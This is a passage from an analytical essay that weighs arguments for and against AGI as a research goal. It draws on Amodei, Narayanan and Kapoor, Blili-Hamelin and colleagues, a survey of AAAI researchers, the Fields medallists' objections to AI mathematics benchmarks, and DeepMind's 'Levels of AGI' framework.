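Amodei asks the same question as Mukunda but answers it differently. He doesn't think intelligence is enough on its own, or that a superior intelligence would transform the world at once, but he also rejects the idea that real-world data and social factors would leave it with little to add. He proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much each further increase in intelligence achieves and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful.

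Amodei's estimate is higher partly because he imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs people and invents new measuring tools, as well as analysing data. It would therefore work on the slow parts of the process too. He also argues that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, which the arithmetic about trial size supports. And he is interested in the rate of progress, which can increase even if each drug still takes eight years. Ten times as many good candidates would eventually mean ten times as many new drugs per year, if there were enough patients and money to test them. At present, fewer than one in ten American adults with cancer joins a trial of a treatment.

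The evidence from real drugs is limited. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues examined how molecules discovered with the help of AI had performed in clinical trials. In the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 80–90% succeeded, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. In the second stage, which begins to test whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, similar to the rate for other drugs. If success rates in the later stages stayed the same, the higher rate in the first would lead to about 70% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. But few of these molecules had reached the second stage, and all of them predate today's AI agents.

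One drug that has gone further than most is Insilico Medicine's treatment for a lung disease that scars the tissue. The company used AI both to choose what the drug should act on and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small to establish how well the drug works or whether it is safe over several years.

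### AI as "normal technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the argument about bottlenecks to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products, and argue that the later stages move at the speed of human institutions even when invention is fast.

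Some critics of AGI as a goal use electric power as an example of how slowly a technology can deliver its benefits. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factories made large gains only after their owners had reorganized the buildings and the work around production lines.

Some knowledge also comes only from trying things in the real world. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours by playing itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades to build, because developers couldn't safely let cars that drove badly learn on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever AI would have to experiment on people, as in medicine or economic policy.

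*AGI is not a milestone*, which followed about two weeks later, applies this argument to AGI itself and uses the Manhattan Project as a contrast. Everyone could see when the bomb worked, and it changed the world at once. The paper predicts that neither will be true of AGI. It argues that the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on the work AGI can do, describes the state of the world more than a machine. Whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which the paper opposes.

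Critics also doubt that cheap discoveries would do much for growth, because the weakest sector holds back the rest. If AI did half of the economy's work for free, and people still needed the other half in the same proportion, output could at most double, even after everyone had moved to the remaining work. That would still be an enormous gain. The limit would disappear if AI systems and robots could do the other half too, so the argument is weaker against a machine that could do nearly everything.

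The AI Futures Project, whose members expect much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cites a medical association's survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys must have covered different uses or different kinds of doctor, so neither settles how quickly medicine is changing.

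The AI Futures Project also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so twenty years can't be a fixed limit on how fast an AI system learns. This is a good reply about learning, but a developer also has to show that the system is safe, which can take millions of kilometres of driving even if the system learned in an afternoon. A drug that a machine designed perfectly at the first attempt would also still have to be shown to be safe, and that can take a long time too.

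The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mainly about AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to adopt their own systems immediately, use them to build superintelligence, and then use that to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design can't remove limits outside the machine, but they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeats that the framework holds unless a break of this kind occurs.

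### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people with good tools are already near the limit of possible performance at these tasks. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, says both predictions are proving wrong. It adds that people once seemed stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures, but AlphaFold reached about 90%. A plateau in human performance may therefore not be a limit for AI.

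The prediction has held for forecasting, but narrowly. In December 2026, Ben Wilson reported that a team of ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus, a statistical tie. The gap was about 20 points in spring 2025. If the trend continues, AI will soon be clearly ahead.

The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that giving to charity doesn't count as acting against one's own interests, since people often do it willingly. The prediction is difficult to test in the most important cases, because researchers can't ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

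People who are more hostile to AI have also objected to the word "normal". Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, contrasts it with the title of the pair's previous book, *AI Snake Oil*.

Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis has also shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise people who stop thinking once they have identified clinical trials as the bottleneck. They ask whether regulators could make trials faster, and what prevents companies from doing more tests by computer simulation. On this view, the bottleneck is a reason to reform drug testing, and reform would make better AI more valuable.

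### What else the money could have done

Even if AGI would bring large benefits, spending the same money on something else might bring larger ones. R&D World quotes Gary Marcus calling the pursuit of AGI "literally a trillion dollar bet". He says AGI might not be the right goal for now and offers AlphaFold 3 as an example of what to build instead.

Mukunda writes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend roughly $760 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. That is about 16 times the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research.

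But opportunity cost depends on what people would otherwise have done with the money, and these companies would probably not have given it to hospitals. Much of the equipment also has other uses, since the same kinds of chip can run AlphaFold. AlphaFold, Marcus's favourite alternative, is itself partly a product of the pursuit he criticises, because it came from DeepMind, which put AGI in its first business plan.

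Medicine offers examples of cheap improvements that nobody had made. In March 2020 British researchers began testing existing drugs on covid patients in ordinary hospitals. Within about 100 days they found that dexamethasone, a steroid doctors had used for about 60 years, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The discovery required a well-organised trial but very little new thinking. It would support the case against AGI only if spending on AI prevented such trials by taking their funding or staff.

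Economists can look for such effects in prices and salaries. If data centres push up the price of electricity, or AI companies raise the salaries that other laboratories must match, other projects will get less done with the same budget. Researchers can also compare places that lost people to AI companies with similar places that didn't. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin did this with universities, and found that students started fewer AI companies after their AI professors left for industry.

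François Chollet said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He said this was because leading companies had stopped publishing their research and excitement about language models had drawn people away from other ideas.

We can partly test the first reason by measuring how long secrets last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with similar results. But other companies may have kept their secrets longer, and DeepSeek already knew such a model was possible.

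The second reason is harder to test, because nobody can observe what researchers would have discovered without ChatGPT. But a funder could give comparable teams the same budget, assign some to language models and others to neglected approaches, and compare their progress on problems chosen in advance. If the neglected approaches did much better, that would be evidence that too many people were working on language models.

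The delay also can't be longer than the time between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the arrival of AGI. If developers reach AGI before late 2027, the delay will have been less than five years, the shortest that Chollet suggested. If AGI is still decades away and needs a method that few people are working on today, his estimate could be right or even too low.

Hospitals face a smaller version of the same problem, because staff who install one AI system have less time for other work. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* suggests asking whether a hospital has ever turned down an AI system that worked technically but lacked clinical evidence. A hospital that never has is probably adopting AI to keep up with competitors, and may not know whether these systems help its patients.

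## How the goal affects research, investment and public debate

Chollet thinks the field lost years by concentrating on language models, but he still wants AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the goal itself misdirects researchers. They claim that talk of AGI worsens six existing problems, which they call traps, that make it hard for AI researchers to choose good goals. They don't argue that AGI is impossible, and they deliberately leave it undefined.

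### Six traps

People who use the term AGI may wrongly think they share a goal, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the illusion of consensus. When Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app, but someone who had learned the term from Hendrycks and colleagues would have expected a machine with long-term memory. The harm comes from using the term as if everyone had already agreed on its meaning. Disagreement itself can be useful, as arguments about what privacy means have helped people adapt the idea to new technology.

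A vague goal also makes claims hard to refute, a trap that "Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" calls "supercharging bad science". In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that they could work out the approximate latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal activity, and suggested that the model had the basic ingredients of a "world model". Patrick Altmeyer and colleagues then found similar patterns in far simpler models, including some that only transform their data at random. The original finding supports the claim if "world model" means only that the model contains the information, but much more evidence is needed to show that the model reasons with a map.

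Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that researchers often explore many possibilities and then report the best result as if they had predicted it. If a team tries 20 changes that do nothing, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Another trap is to treat a choice about values as purely technical. Choosing the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence means deciding which abilities matter, even though the formula looks like neutral mathematics. Its weights make being an excellent doctor count for almost nothing.

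Luck and incentives can also determine which goal researchers pursue, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the goal lottery. They borrow the idea from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who pointed out that neural networks took off in the 2010s partly because chips already developed for video games suited their arithmetic. Similarly, researchers pursue top scores on popular benchmarks because they bring prestige and money, whether or not the scores mean much to users. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that this has happened even with Chollet's ARC tests, which he hoped would draw researchers toward neglected ideas.

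"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the extra work programmers face later when they take shortcuts now. A hospital that buys a general assistant, for instance, can put off deciding whether staff should use it to write letters or to suggest diagnoses. It will still have to decide later, after staff have formed habits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things researchers have meant by "general", including handling many tasks, many kinds of data, or data unlike the training examples. Like Gebru and Torres, they think a system with no stated purpose is hard to test.

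The last trap is excluding people from decisions that affect them. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled some Black people as gorillas. Eight years later, The New York Times found that Google's and Apple's photo apps still did not label gorillas at all, apparently because the companies feared repeating the mistake. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AGI makes exclusion worse, because only a few rich companies can afford the computing power, and because a machine supposedly expert in everything makes other experts seem unnecessary.

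These are real problems, but most of the examples would have happened even if nobody had mentioned AGI. The photo app was a specialised system, and psychologists have the same trouble with chance results. The claim that AGI makes the problems worse is plausible for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, which come from the words "general" and "intelligence". To test the claim for the other problems, someone would need to compare papers that appeal to AGI with similar papers that don't, and count how many define their main terms and how many of their results other teams can reproduce.

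### Values inside the definitions

*Unsocial Intelligence*, published a year earlier by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, compares the choices behind different tests of machine intelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, proposed asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson preferred to measure the share of human jobs a machine could do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an average American home to make coffee.

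A trading program might pass Suleyman's test without being able to hold a conversation, and a household robot might pass the coffee test but fail at every office job. Companies that adopted different tests would build different machines.

OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" also involves a choice about which work counts. In the usual sense, it includes a paid carer's work but not the same work done unpaid by someone looking after an elderly parent. A developer following the definition strictly would care about the task only when someone is paid to do it.

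Every goal involves choices like these, including the goal of curing malaria before baldness. The objection is therefore to hiding the choices, and a company could meet it without giving up AGI by explaining its choices and letting other people challenge them. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more than an explanation. They argue that if only large corporations describe a technology meant to change everyone's life, power will decide whose values win.

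### Specific goals, many goals, and more people choosing them

The 2025 paper recommends that researchers state their goals much more precisely, pursue many goals and methods at once, and involve more people in choosing them, including users, experts in other fields, and the workers who label training data. A precise goal might be to halve the errors in transcribing a particular language, because a team could tell whether it had met that goal.

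The second recommendation would mean sharing computing power more evenly among different approaches. Whether that is wise depends on how much each one costs to test. Suppose ten approaches each have an independent 10% chance of working. If testing one takes a tenth of the budget, testing all ten gives a 65% chance that at least one works, compared with 10% for spending everything on one. But if a proper test takes the whole budget, researchers would learn nothing from splitting it. Large language models are closer to the expensive case, because some of their abilities became reliable only in models that no university could afford to train. Many other ideas are cheap enough to test in parallel.

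Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They admit they can't rule this out, but give three reasons against it. People usually want AGI to be a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. The words "intelligence" and "general" will attract hype however carefully anyone defines them. And if the field needs one overall goal, they would prefer "supporting and benefiting human beings".

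That last goal is hard to reconcile with their demand for precision. OpenAI already says its mission is to benefit all of humanity, so adopting the phrase wouldn't change what the company does. Their worry about hype is more convincing, but it is about a word, and a company can stop using a word and keep the same plans.

### Whose interests the word serves

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) make a more political argument. They describe the term "AGI" as a vague promise of abundance that helps executives avoid accountability while collecting investment and public money. They begin with the January 2025 White House announcement of Stargate, a plan for enormous AI data centres. Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was an investor, said at the event that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow.

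Some critics of the AGI goal cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for saying that we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They also think promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025.

Stargate is their best example, because one of its investors gave AGI as a reason for the project. The ban is weaker evidence of the term's influence, since the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Another of their examples, the governor of California's hope that AI would help with traffic and homelessness, is about AI in general and doesn't depend on believing in AGI. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* extends the accusation to people who warn that AGI could cause human extinction, arguing that they have sped up the industry as much as anyone.

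In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), an essay for MIT Technology Review, Will Douglas Heaven compares believers in AGI with people awaiting the Second Coming or a rescue by UFO. He calls a machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Conspiracy theories are bad guides because their believers treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up, so nothing can change their minds. Some forecasters of AGI behave a little like this, moving the date each time it passes. But much of the recent evidence for progress comes from public tests that AI systems could have failed, such as unsolved problems in mathematics. The companies are also quite open about what they are trying to build.

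Even if the term "AGI" serves the companies' interests, AGI could still be a good goal. Vaccine makers profit when people believe in vaccines, and vaccines still work. A speaker's motive affects how much we should trust them. Suppose an executive would be 90% likely to announce that AGI is near whether or not it was. The announcement would then be no evidence that AGI is either near or far away, so listeners should ignore it and look at test results. Likewise, critics with books to sell may deserve less trust, but their motive isn't evidence that they are wrong.

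If AGI means a system that earns $100 billion in profits, as in OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft, the goal is itself a commercial interest, and people can fairly object that it is not a goal for science or the public. The agreement also gave the term legal force, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the experts would still need a definition of AGI.

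### From AGI to superintelligence

Some of the people building AGI also disliked the term. Amodei, who prefers to write about "powerful AI", said in January 2025 that he had always thought of AGI as a marketing term. A month later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would look for much faster economic growth instead. In August Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because people define it so differently. All three kept building more capable systems even though they disliked the term.

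The term "superintelligence" spread over the same period. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, toward superintelligence. Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November. Opponents adopted the term too, as in the October 2025 statement against superintelligence and the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced the following year.

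The retreat from the term "AGI" was only partial. OpenAI still used it in 2026, for its mission and when it released Astra. By then, leaders mostly described AGI as something they had reached or were about to reach, and superintelligence as what came next.

Hanna and Bender think "AGI" came into fashion because marketing had overused "AI" until it no longer inspired awe. If they are right, we would expect companies to find another word once "AGI" became ordinary. But companies would also need a new word if they were getting close to building AGI, so a new word doesn't show which explanation is right. To judge that, we have to look at what the systems can do.

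Lawmakers have a practical reason not to rely on the term AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025 found that the term's meaning was contested and that the risks did not depend on a single milestone. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it could not do an accountant's job.

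### What AI researchers think

AAAI (2025), a report by a panel appointed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, includes a survey of 475 people. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. The survey's answers about AGI appear in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

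| Subject | Most common view | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | Unlikely or very unlikely | 76% |
| What to put first | An acceptable balance of risks and benefits, ahead of pursuing AGI directly | 77% |
| Whether to halt AGI research until there are full safety mechanisms | No | 70% |
| Whether AGI should be under public control | Yes | 82% |

Critics of AGI often cite the 77% of respondents who put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI. These respondents don't necessarily oppose AGI, because the question asked them to rank two aims, and someone who wants AGI may also want it to be acceptably safe. On another question, 70% rejected a halt to AGI research. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% gave both answers.

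The 76% is also easy to misread, because the question did not cover when AGI would arrive or whether another approach would produce it. The survey ran between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were just appearing. A respondent could have answered that scaling current approaches was unlikely to be enough, expected developers to add new training methods, and been right about both.

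Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, 31% answered the questions about AI with a physical body, and 55% answered those about reasoning. If about a third answered the questions on AGI, the percentages come from about 150 people, and the 76% would have a margin of error of about seven points. People with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to take part. Academics also see less of the companies' unpublished work, though they have less of a financial stake in the answer.

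The survey supports the complaint about hype. In the panel's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, about three-quarters of respondents thought hype was driving the direction of AI research. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but researchers are well placed to notice what their colleagues and funders are pursuing.

### Mathematics as a benchmark

AI companies have spent heavily on proving theorems because they regard it as a step toward general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. In June 2026 more than 150 professors objected in the Leiden Declaration that companies were using particular mathematical tasks as misleading measures of general reasoning. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, told AFP that the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment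 (Geo News, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026).

On 8 September OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Three days later, 25 mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that they wrote it quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

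The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. People used to need new ideas to solve a famous problem, so a solution was a good sign that somebody had understood something new. If a machine can produce a proof that nobody understands, a solution is no longer a reliable sign of understanding. This resembles Goodhart's law in economics, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

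As an example of what people gain by working on a problem, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began by looking at the gaps between successive cubes.

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Gaps between them | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Gaps between the gaps | 12, 18, 24 |
| Gaps again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that the last row is always the same number, and that something similar happens with any power. This pattern didn't prove the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he later studied them.

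Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the declaration, says that being airdropped onto the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. The comparison works for what the climber gains, but a proof, unlike a person on the summit, is also useful to others. Mathematicians and engineers can rely on a theorem however it was found. They can also study the proof afterwards, though OpenAI's 166-page paper made this harder by including little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

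How OpenAI chose the problem also fits the complaint. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* reports that an OpenAI team began the project because of rumours that Anthropic had already solved the problem, and spent $15–20 million on computing for a problem with a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work, The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports.

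In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), who also has a Fields Medal, agrees that mathematics is in crisis. But he thinks some mathematicians want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others, including him, want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks understanding changes over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. They may, but only if enough people still want to do that work after a company has received the credit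 for the result.

AI has already changed at least one line of research. Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. He says language models can now prove them without such insights, which removes one of the main reasons for the work, although he still finds it valuable. The example shows how success on a benchmark can remove the practical reason for studying the question behind it. It is not evidence that AGI is the wrong goal, because the change came from another method succeeding.

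A specialised theorem prover would have raised most of the same problems, so the declaration is mainly an objection to racing for famous results. AGI is relevant because companies want those results as evidence of general ability. If the medallists are right, fields where AI has settled the central problem should start to attract fewer students and produce fewer new concepts than similar fields where it has not, but it is too early to know.

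### The case for a shared ambition

Supporters of AGI as a goal can answer that a large, exciting aim attracts money and talented people, and helps them to coordinate. Chip companies coordinated in a similar way from the 1990s until 2016 by publishing a shared roadmap of how small the parts of a chip should be in each coming year, so that the makers of lenses, chemicals and silicon wafers could be ready for the same generation of chips. But the roadmap was useful because it was specific, and a supplier can't work out from the goal of building AGI what to make or by when.

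In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind tried to make the goal more specific. Their paper, "Levels of AGI", rates systems on how well they perform and on whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
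| Competent | At least as good as half of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues replace a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels, so a system can count as AGI at one level but not the next. They rate autonomy separately, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts by itself, because the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on how people use it.

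To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, and the paper left the list of tasks for later. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of skilled adults at nine out of ten abilities, but only 5% at the tenth, remembering what it learned yesterday. It averages 86% and is an expert on most tasks, but it would do very badly at any job that depends on memory. DeepMind's later ten-faculty scheme helps because it measures each ability separately.

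*Unsocial Intelligence* criticises the levels for leaving out physical tasks without explaining why, although these are no harder to test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also note that Morris and colleagues start by seeking a neutral common language, but then include some hard-to-measure abilities because people value them. Even so, the 2025 paper accepts that the levels reduce the illusion of consensus, since people who use them have to say which AGI they mean.

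AlphaFold suggests how a broad ambition and a precise target can work together. DeepMind recruited people and raised money to build AGI, but its protein team worked toward a high score in a biennial contest to predict protein structures that scientists have measured but not yet published. The team could use its scores to judge whether its methods were working, which it could not have done with the company's mission. It is less clear that the mission was necessary. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators, had spent decades working on proteins at a university without a mission to build AGI.
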